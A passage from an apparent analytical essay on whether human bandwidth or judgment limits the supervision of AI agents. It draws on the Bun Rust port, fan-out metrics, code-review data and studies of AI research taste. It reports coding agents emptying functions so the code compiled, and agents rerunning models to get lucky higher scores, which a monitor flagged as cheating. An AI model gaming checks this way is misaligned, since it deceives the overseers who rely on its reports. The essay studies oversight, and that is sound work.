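535,496 lines × 30 characters/line × 1 bit/character ≈ 16 million bits.

Both assumptions about code are guesses. Under them, the Rust version, which had grown to about 780,000 lines by July, holds 23 million bits. Sumner would have needed about 45 ten-hour days to dictate even the 16 million bits.

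A fourfold shortfall is more serious than it may seem, because people write software at far below ten bits a second. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If each worked 1,800 hours, they would have settled the 16 million bits at 0.8 bits a second per person. So even when people write every line themselves, something other than throughput takes up most of their time.

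Sumner also used little of his 4 million bits on planning. Before the agents translated anything, he spent about three hours working out with Claude how to turn Zig patterns into Rust ones. At ten bits a second, he could have contributed at most 108,000 bits in that time, less than 1% of the 16 million.

Most of the rest was in the old code. A model trained on both Zig and Rust can predict much of a function's Rust version from the Zig original and the translation rules, so the description length is short. Sumner made it shorter by asking for a translation so literal that his team would recognise their old code, and leaving improvements for later. Bun's tests then exposed many of the remaining mistakes. They contain over a million checks and are written in a third language, so they could run unchanged on the new version. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did.

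People had supplied those bits over the previous five years by writing Bun and its tests, so the port doesn't show that one person can specify half a million lines of new software in 11 days.

### What Sumner decided

Sumner made relatively few decisions, but several affected the whole program. He chose Rust over C++ and over stricter rules for writing Zig. He had the agents translate everything at once, because a gradual rewrite would have needed temporary code. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448, and he decided when to merge.

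In between, he watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At one point, agents were getting code to compile by emptying the functions that contained errors, and adding long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. His rule is about 100 characters long, so it carries perhaps 100 bits, or ten seconds of throughput. The problem had stopped a few hours later. But he had to read the agents' output to notice the problem before he could write the rule.

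Sumner could not read all the code the agents wrote. At their fastest, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, or 7,800 words at six words a line, which is more than 30 times as fast as people read non-fiction. Reading the million lines they added would take about 42 ten-hour days, even if code were as easy to read as prose. Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the original, checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and otherwise relied on the tests.

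Writing the code took less time than getting it to work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into making the program run, pass its tests and work on every platform.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before the port and broke because of it. His team has fixed all of them. In one case, the new code had 64, marked in a comment as a placeholder, where the old code had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. Specifying the correction would have taken a few bits, but someone first had to look at that line and realise that it mattered.

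### Agents per person

Robotics researchers have a measure for how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call it fan-out:

fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1.

Unattended time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while its operator ignores it, and attention time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. The same formula applies to coding agents. If an agent runs for 60 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 13. The supervisor spends five minutes on one agent and then an hour on the other twelve, at five minutes each, by which time the first agent needs attention again.

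The formula shows what Sumner gained by grouping his agents into workflows. If each of the 64 agents had needed five minutes of his time, each would have had to run alone for 315 minutes. If each of four workflows had needed five minutes, each would have had to run alone for only 15. Agents got most of their feedback from other agents in the same workflow, so he didn't have to deal with them individually.

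*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) tested the idea with simulated robots. Groups of eight people competed for prize money by searching mazes for ten targets, with 18 robots available to each person. When the robots stopped at the first obstacle, people kept 1.5 active on average. They kept 5.1 active when the robots could plan a way around nearby obstacles, and 9.1 when the maze also had fewer obstacles. Attention time per robot stayed about the same, as the formula predicts. Olsen and Wood couldn't observe attention time directly, so they calculated it from how many robots were active and how long each one ran.

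When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simplest robots, fan-out fell from an average of 2.5 active robots to 0.9, because each robot reached its next obstacle sooner. People also stepped in earlier than necessary, either because they saw a dead end coming or because they did not trust the robot. An agent that could safely run for an hour therefore saves its supervisor little time if she checks it every ten minutes.

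The formula also assumes that robots need help at convenient times. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, criticize it for assuming that the operator switches from one robot to the next under ideal conditions, with no false alarms. Suppose each of 13 agents runs for an average of 60 minutes, then needs an average of 5 minutes of attention, and both times vary randomly (with exponential distributions). Then about two agents are waiting for the supervisor on average, yet she has nothing to do 15% of the time.

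OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest to measuring fan-out for coding agents. In mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The ratio is not the maximum a person could supervise, because researchers also do other things, and it averages over very different users. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at public prices, while someone at the 90th percentile used over $7,000.

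OpenAI also grouped researchers' agent tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. An agent may work much faster than a person, so the agents didn't necessarily run for hours before they needed help. The fan-out formula requires the time between interventions and the time each one took, and OpenAI reports neither. The figures are also the company's own, rely on an AI classifier, and exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

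### When code arrives faster than people can check it

At most software companies, a programmer submits a set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this process at a company whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

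Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. Not all of that increase was due to AI. The main estimate of AI's effect, by He and colleagues, is a factor of 1.46, and two alternative methods gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The increase does not seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

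The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. We would expect this if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention for careful work. AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, which suggests that the pattern didn't arise because later code needed fewer comments.

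The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and his colleagues warn that these measures of quality miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. It is therefore too early to tell whether the company was right that many changes did not need a human reviewer.

Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor. Among "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents, the rate fell below 30%. But these developers' rate was already only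 about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so their habits explain part of the difference.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined what reaches users. They matched developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. Using data on more than 100,000 people, they estimated the combined effect of using every generation of AI coding tool. Commits, the small batches in which programmers save their changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, rose by only 30%.

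Their explanation is that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra human work. With a single stage of production and equal weights, a simplified version of their model is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Y is output, A is the amount of code, and H is the human effort that goes into turning it into a product. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling both the code and the human effort doubles output. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

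The model fits the pattern, but that doesn't show that checking limits releases. A developer may also release little because she hasn't decided what is worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps, so a shortage of interested users may be part of the explanation.

### Is human checking the scarce input?

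Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect human supervision to run increasingly short. They compare the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automation, while verification depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. This widens the gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check. It would also explain why early AI products were chatbots, image generators and short pieces of code, whose results a user can check in seconds.

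Catalini and colleagues use an economic model, not measurements, to argue that when checking costs more than doing the work, a company can gain by skipping it, especially if others will bear part of the cost of mistakes. They also expect the supply of checkers to shrink, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that agents are taking over. The company in He and colleagues' paper fits one part of the model, since it kept up with its agents by reviewing a smaller share of their work.

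The main reply is that a person doesn't have to check everything herself. Once someone has written a test, a computer can run it on every later version. Sumner would have needed weeks to read the new code, but the tests could run on six platforms within a day. But someone must first decide what to test, and most new projects do not start with a million checks that people wrote for an earlier version.

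A mathematical proof can replace even more reading than tests can, because it covers every case its statement describes, not just particular ones, and a computer can check it. If a program that sorts names had such a proof, a person would only need to read the claim that the output contains the same names in alphabetical order, however long the program is. Rust's compiler provides a limited guarantee of this kind against certain memory errors, except in blocks of code marked as unsafe. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines are in such blocks. Someone looking for the causes of those errors could start there, with about 11 hours of reading instead of 328. But the compiler did not catch the placeholder of 64, because a wrong limit on file names is not a memory error.

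AI reviewers can look for a wider range of mistakes, but Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each miss one mistake in ten. If they miss mistakes independently, one in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same ones, one in ten does.

Sumner tried to keep his reviewing agents independent by showing them only the changes, without the author's reasoning, and telling them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs, including one where two parts of the program would have released the same memory. But the agents that wrote the code and those that reviewed it were all copies of Claude. Most of the regressions came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig's "assert" always runs the code inside it, but the Rust version that the agents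 used drops that code from released software. Copies of one model may well share a blind spot for these differences, though human reviewers could easily have missed them too.

### Minutes or bits?

The number of agents an engineer can supervise depends heavily on whether throughput or attention limits her. Suppose each agent needs a new 300-character instruction after every hour of work. The instruction carries about 300 bits, which takes 30 seconds at ten bits a second, so an engineer limited only by throughput could supervise 121 agents. If she also needs four and a half minutes to read what each agent did and decide what it should do next, she can supervise 13.

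Olsen and Wood's experiments suggest that the extra minutes matter more. They divide the time a person spends attending to robots into choosing which robot to help, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. They found that with several robots, giving the command took up little of that time. In another test, they shrank the display so people had to scroll around the maze. The attention each robot needed rose by 25% to 46%, although the commands carried no more information.

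The difference is even larger for code review. If a reviewer accepts 85% of pull requests, each decision to accept or reject carries about 0.6 bits. A thousand decisions carry about 600 bits, so a rate of ten bits a second would allow a person to review a thousand pull requests in a minute, which nobody can do.

A defender of the ceiling view could answer that reading has a bit rate too. People read at about 20 bits a second, and the estimate of 42 days for reading Bun's new code follows from that rate. When someone has to read all of a text, measuring the work in bits or in minutes gives the same result. But a supervisor rarely reads everything, and how much she has to read depends on the tests and on how far she trusts the agent. Some passages also take longer to understand than others with the same number of bits.

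Minutes of attention therefore predict how many agents an engineer can supervise better than bits do, but only for a given standard of checking. Olsen and Goodrich measure unattended time until a robot's performance becomes unacceptable. If the operator accepts worse performance, fan-out rises even though neither she nor the robot has improved. Likewise, a reviewer can keep up with any number of coding agents by approving every pull request unread.

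Some minutes of supervision also give more control than others. When agents began emptying out functions, Sumner could have spent his time repairing a few by hand. Instead, he changed the instructions, and the agents stopped doing it anywhere in the program.

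## Choosing which experiment to run: whether judgment is the scarce input

A supervisor who can't read everything her agents produce has to choose what to check and what to have them do next. According to the judgment reply, the quality of those choices limits her more than their number. This claim requires that choices carrying the same number of bits can differ greatly in value, which is a mathematical question. It also requires that good choices are harder to come by than fast ones, which has to be tested by experiment. If machines turn out to choose better than people, judgment could matter a great deal without people contributing it.

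### What one answer is worth

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, objected that Shannon's measure ignores what is at stake. He proposed measuring information by how much better a decision turns out, on average, because someone knew it beforehand:

value of information = E[max U(a, x)] − max E[U(a, x)].

U(a, x) is the payoff of action a when the unknown fact is x, E is the average over the possible values of x, and max picks the best action. In the first term the person learns x before choosing, while in the second she chooses without knowing it.

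Suppose a laboratory can afford only one of two projects. Exactly one of them would work, with a 50% chance for each. A director who guesses gets half the payoff on average and a director who knows which project works gets all of it, so knowing is worth half the payoff. That is $1 if a working project brings in $2, and $1 billion if it brings in $2 billion. In both cases the answer is one bit, which the director can state in a tenth of a second at ten bits a second.

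Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. In dollar terms, its costs could be anything up to $1 million and its lowest rival's bid anything up to $2 million, with all values equally likely. The company does best to bid $1.25 million, which earns $281,000 on average. Learning its costs in advance would add about $10,000 to that, while learning the rival's bid would add $281,000. Yet narrowing down either figure to a thousandth of its range takes the same ten bits.

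A bit is worth nothing if the person would do the same thing whatever the answer. In *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression*, Walsh (2026) compares two cases in which a decision-maker is 90% confident. The evidence comes from a sound source in one case and a fragile source in the other. Acting is worth 0.50 in the sound case and −0.10 in the fragile one, while checking first is worth 0.35 in both. If the cases are equally likely, someone who can't tell them apart should check, and gets 0.35. Someone who can tell them apart averages 0.425, so the bit that distinguishes them is worth 0.075. But if acting on the fragile source were worth 0.40, the decision-maker should act in both cases, and the same bit would be worthless.

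### When a bit is worth a doubling

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, found a case in which bits do measure value. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) concerns a gambler who receives tips over a private wire before anyone else knows the result. Suppose he bets at even money on a fair coin. If the tips are always right, each one carries one bit, and he can double his money with each bet by staking all of it. If they are sometimes wrong, he should stake only part of his money. Kelly showed that with the best stakes his capital grows, in the long run, by a factor of 2^I per bet, where I is the mutual information between the tip and the result. Fees, betting limits or badly chosen stakes reduce this growth, so a bit is worth at most one doubling of his capital.

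Even for a gambler, a bit has no fixed dollar value. It is worth $100 if he has $100 and $1 million if he has $1 million. The number of bits he receives determines how fast his capital grows because he can stake any share of his money, reinvest his winnings and bet again on the same terms. A laboratory director can rarely do this. Running part of a vaccine trial doesn't yield a proportional part of the benefit, and the chance to run a decisive experiment may come up only once.

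### Judgment measured in bits

Kelly's tips are verdicts, so his result suggests a way of scoring anyone who gives verdicts. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions on which both answers are equally likely. If she is right with probability p, whichever answer is correct, each verdict carries

I = 1 − H(p)

bits about the right answer, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At 60% accuracy that is 0.03 bits, and at 90% it is 0.53. Two people who each give one verdict a minute can therefore differ eighteenfold in how much they convey about the right answer.

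Whether eighteen is the right ratio depends on what the verdicts are for:

| Accuracy | Bits per verdict | Value of one verdict on a $1 million choice | $100 after 20 even-money bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | $0 | $100 |
| 60% | 0.03 | $100,000 | $150 |
| 75% | 0.19 | $250,000 | $1,370 |
| 90% | 0.53 | $400,000 | $157,000 |

The third column uses the laboratory's choice between two projects, with a payoff of $1 million. In this case, the 90% judge is worth only four times as much as the 60% judge. The last column assumes that exactly the expected share of the 20 tips is right and that the gambler stakes the best fraction each time. The gap between the judges is far larger here because the gambler reinvests his winnings. Someone who needs only one reliable answer could replace the 90% judge with a majority vote of about 40 people who are each right 60% of the time, if their errors are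 independent.

A defender of the ceiling view could adopt this measure and count only the bits that people convey about the right answer. Good judgment would then raise a person's bit rate. But the figure of ten bits a second would no longer apply, because it comes from tasks such as typing, where people can see the right answer. On questions whose answers nobody knows yet, the rate varies from person to person and can be close to zero even for someone who answers quickly.

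The formula also leaves out what counts as right. Someone who is wrong every time scores a full bit per verdict, because anyone who knows this can do the opposite of what she says. A drug company director who is right 90% of the time about which of two drugs will make more money scores 0.53 bits per verdict, the same as a health minister who is right equally often about which will save more lives.

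### Cheap tools and the demand for judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model what happens to judgment when machines take over other parts of a decision. They treat AI as a source of cheap prediction and define judgment as working out what each outcome would be worth.

A head teacher has to decide whether to hold sports day on the field or in the hall. The hall is worth 5 points in any weather. The day will be either hot or drizzly, with equal probability, and the field is worth 10 points in one kind of weather and 0 in the other. A perfect forecast raises the average from 5 to 7.5, but only if she has worked out whether heat or drizzle would be worse for the children. Her judgment and the forecast are therefore complements: each makes the other more valuable.

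Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that this holds as long as judgment is not too difficult. If the forecast distinguishes a hundred kinds of weather, the head teacher has a hundred cases to think through. She may well give up and book the hall every year, in which case even a perfect forecast is no use to her.

Their later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), covers tools that help people carry out mental work. In this model, the tools replace skill in doing the work. As they get better, the ability to notice that something is worth starting or improving always becomes more valuable. The ability to know which action is best in a given situation may gain or lose value, depending on the tool. The head teacher's judgment could lose value once the school has recorded enough of her past decisions for a program to predict the next one. Her preferences would still be the standard,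 but nobody would need to ask her each year.

Cheap testing can also replace judgment directly. Suppose one of ten ideas works and each test costs $10,000. Testing them in random order takes 5.5 tests on average, so picking the right one first would save $45,000. If agents cut the cost of a test to $100, it would save only $450. However, agents also produce more ideas. If one idea in a thousand works, random testing takes about 500 tests, and picking the right one first saves nearly $50,000 even at $100 a test. These figures assume that a test reliably shows whether an idea works.

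Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) makes both arguments informally. It says that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, so the question becomes which experiments are worth running, and Anthropic considers research taste a human advantage "for now". But it also argues that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Researchers usually scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and Anthropic thinks this kind of progress depends mainly on how many experiments they can run and how fast. If so, taste may be scarce without slowing the field much.

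### Can experts tell which idea will work?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested one part of research taste. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot past its safety rules, and removed the results from the descriptions. The task was to predict which method had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks.

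Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 pairs, with five researchers per pair, and spent about nine minutes on each. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time. The best researcher on each topic reached 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked these researchers by their scores on the same pairs, so that figure is biased upward. With only 45 pairs, luck could shift any of these scores by about 15 points in either direction. The experts may therefore be somewhat better than chance, but probably not by much.

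If someone spends nine minutes judging which of two ideas works and is right 60% of the time, her judgment provides 0.03 bits of information about the answer. At ten bits a second, she could type over 5,000 bits in that time, so faster output would not help her choose.

A version of the language model GPT-4.1 that was fine-tuned on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and could look up papers scored 64.4% on the same 45 pairs and 77% on all 1,585 test pairs. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues asked the models about every pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. Guessing at random each time would therefore score 25%, so GPT-4.1 may have done slightly better than chance even without the training, although Wen and colleagues call its score no better than guessing.

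Published papers usually report that the new method won, so a model might have learned just to pick the newer one. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea was the better one, although they could not rule out other shortcuts. They also tested the trained system on 33 comparisons from unpublished work, where researchers had spent 103 hours on average implementing each idea. It was right on 21. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. If the accuracy is real, it could help researchers choose which ideas to test, since at 103 hours each they can't try them all.

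Later studies have trained models to judge research ideas by different signs of success. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses much smaller models and 11,488 pairs of ideas, again with benchmark results as the standard. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact, and uses citations to measure it. The resulting model also worked on papers from later years and unfamiliar fields, and its advantage remained when the compared papers had similar authors, institutions, dates and topics. But predicting citations means predicting what other researchers will take up, which can differ from what is true or useful.

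*IdeaTaste* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about AI. It compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that people in four areas of computing later did. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and producing up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. They were better at finding the directions a field would take than at turning them into the concrete approaches researchers then pursued. But this standard rewards agreement with human researchers, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would apparently get no credit.

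### Two rejected papers

Picking the better of two described ideas is a small part of research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central question from each of two unpublished conference submissions and gave each agent six days, $3,000 of model use and time on graphics processors. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and, on a scale from 1 to 6, gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

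The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. Their initial hypotheses resembled those the authors had started with, but the agents dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and tried no others, though it had 110 hours left. It argued instead that no solution existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

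Deciding whether to drop an approach takes one bit, yet each of these decisions shaped the rest of the project. More throughput would not have helped, since both agents finished with over half their model budget unspent. They also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process. But the reviews mixed fatal faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent its whole budget in about two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and again produced no novel contribution.

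The experiment covered only two projects. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had answered the same questions themselves, and were among the evaluation's co-authors. Several members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. No human team had to answer the questions in six days, so the experiment shows that the agents lacked judgment but not how common judgment is among people.

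An internal Anthropic test gives a more favourable picture of AI judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour during a session with its AI model, Claude. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic says it chose moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, so the test is better evidence of progress between models than of how they compare with people. The judge may also favour answers like its own, since it comes from the same family of models.

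### Twenty-eight researchers against 150 attempts

The strongest evidence that judgment may be unnecessary comes from tasks where results are easy to test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, received a score and tried again.

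For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours to develop them. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. On the deception problem, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%.

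Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison. The agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects lucky measurements. Even without that luck, making more attempts is a big advantage. The researchers had roughly four ideas per problem. If people and agents drew their ideas from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four only about one, so the agents could have won without having better taste than the researchers.

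Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that each started from one human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The runs with human ideas did no better. This is good evidence that an expert's first suggestion adds little when agents can test many methods and abandon bad ones, but it is weak evidence about problems where one test takes months.

People still chose the ten problems, the benchmarks and the limits on damage to the model's other abilities. The choice of benchmarks mattered because when the agents trained against only one, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. A monitor also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those, an agent had rerun the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

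### Who leads the work

If people contributed only judgment, we would expect AI to do a growing share of the work while people kept choosing its goals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) introduced the Anthropic R&D Automation Index to track how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working without any human. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At AL5, the AI would also have to identify the problem itself, and none of the measured work had reached that level.

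Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records, such as Slack messages, that outsiders can't check. If the models overrate AI's contribution, the index is too high. That bias is less likely to explain the whole increase, unless it grew between February and August.

Even an accurate index would not show who supplies the judgment. A researcher who writes a one-line prompt and supervises the result may have made the most valuable choice in the project, or may have asked for something obvious. The index could reach 90% while people still chose every goal. The term "leads" also allows for frequent corrections, such as those OpenAI's researchers made in over half of their longer successful agent tasks.

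An outside review gives some evidence on whether judgment is limiting progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that the company's models were improving at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

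These findings are compatible. If choosing what to do takes up half of a project's time and gets no faster, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace, whereas if it takes up 5%, the limit is a factor of twenty. We therefore can't tell from the doubling how close the limit is. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR looked at human judgment in particular.

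### What will work and what is wanted

All of these tests measured judgment about what will work. Somebody had already decided that success meant a higher benchmark score, more citations, or a paper good enough for a conference. Past outcomes provide training data for that kind of judgment, and the results so far give little reason to think people will keep an advantage in it where such data are plentiful. They may keep it longer on problems where results arrive slowly or reviewers disagree about quality.

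Judgment about what is wanted is different, because Howard's formula takes the payoffs U as given and a person has to supply them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, for example, the best method for each of the ten problems also made the model worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The agents' methods passed anyway, because Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the loss clearly exceeded the measurement error. With more accurate forecasts, a company can better predict the size of such a trade-off, but it still has to decide how much instruction-following it would give up for, say, a less deceptive model.

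A tool can predict such preferences from people's past choices, perhaps very well for routine matters. But a prediction is correct only if it matches what people want, so people remain the standard even when nobody asks them. That standard is fallible, because people may not have thought about the trade-off or may adopt the tool's view of it, as many writers did with their AI assistants.

It is also unclear in what sense this kind of judgment is scarce. Nearly everyone has preferences, and stating one may take a single bit, but people often lack the time to work out what they prefer in an unfamiliar case, or a way to settle disagreements. Suppose a hospital can fund a trial of either a drug that might prolong life or one that might relieve pain, and its patients disagree about which matters more. A forecaster who is right 90% of the time can say which trial is more likely to succeed. The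 hospital learns which benefit the patients would choose on reflection by giving them time to think and asking them, and raising the forecaster's accuracy to 99% would not replace this.

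## Implants, delegation and a slower pace: what each view implies for the gap between people and AI

Patients might need weeks to work out which of two trials they want, while an AI system could perhaps draft plans for both in a day. How to help people keep up with AI depends on what holds them back. If they send instructions too slowly, they need a faster channel to their machines, which brain implants might provide. If they have too many decisions, they can delegate more of them to the machines. If mistakes grow before anyone can react, slowing the machines down would help.

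### Musk's case for a faster channel

Musk starts from the claim that people communicate less than one bit a second on average. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an August 2024 interview, he reasons that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or parts of words) in a day. He counts one bit per token, which is too low. At one bit a character, a five-letter word carries five bits, so about 17,000 words a day would average one bit a second. Many people probably fall short of that too.

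This is why Musk thinks people would seem like trees to a fast AI. He hoped that implants would reach 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years. In September 2026 he put the peak rate of human communication at about 100 bits a second and repeated that a higher rate would help align AI with people. 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026) reports these remarks and his admission that current devices are still far from the rate he wants. Five weeks later he promised that implants would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing" in a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

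Zheng and Meister expect Musk's implant to carry about ten bits a second because they think the brain, not the fingers, sets the limit. They attribute the opposite belief to what they call the Musk illusion, in which someone who could do any of 1,024 things in the next second feels as if she could do them all at once, though she has to do them one after another.

Musk himself gives two reasons to doubt that more bits would bring more control. He says that a slow channel may be healthy, because people who can say only a few things have to work out what matters most. He also expects people to become more verbose with a faster channel, and compares this to the growth of computer memory. His first computer had 8 kilobytes, so he thought about every byte, whereas a phone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up several megabytes.

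He also says that the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, is much smarter than the limbic system, which he associates with basic drives, yet spends most of its effort keeping the limbic system happy. People might be a "source of will" for AI in the same way. The neuroscience is simplified, but if the comparison holds, a simple system can direct a much smarter one without matching its speed, as long as the smarter one is working for it.

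### How fast implants are

Researchers report implant speeds in characters, words or bits, and the bits do not always measure the same thing. Zheng and Meister cite one implant that decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second at one bit per character, and another that decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute. In a newer study in Nature Neuroscience, two paralysed people typed by attempting to move their fingers. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Inside the neural implant letting paralyzed patients type*, the faster typist reached 110 characters a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, and the other reached 47 characters a minute.

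Neuralink's speech implant reached 75 words a minute with a 5.8% error rate. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) cautions that this result comes from one participant in the first week of use.

Neuralink measures cursor control with a grid of targets that the user selects as quickly and accurately as possible. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) says that its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, reached 4.6 bits a second in his first research session and 8.0 later, while the company's engineers reached about 10 with a mouse. In October 2026 the company announced a record of 11.32 and claimed that this beats most able-bodied people. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that the figure is the company's own and that laboratories use different tasks and formulas.

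An implant's bit rate depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it. The finger-typing implant distinguishes 30 symbols and produces 110 characters a minute. That is 9 bits a second if all symbols are treated as equally likely, as in grid scoring, but 1.8 if each character counts as one bit.

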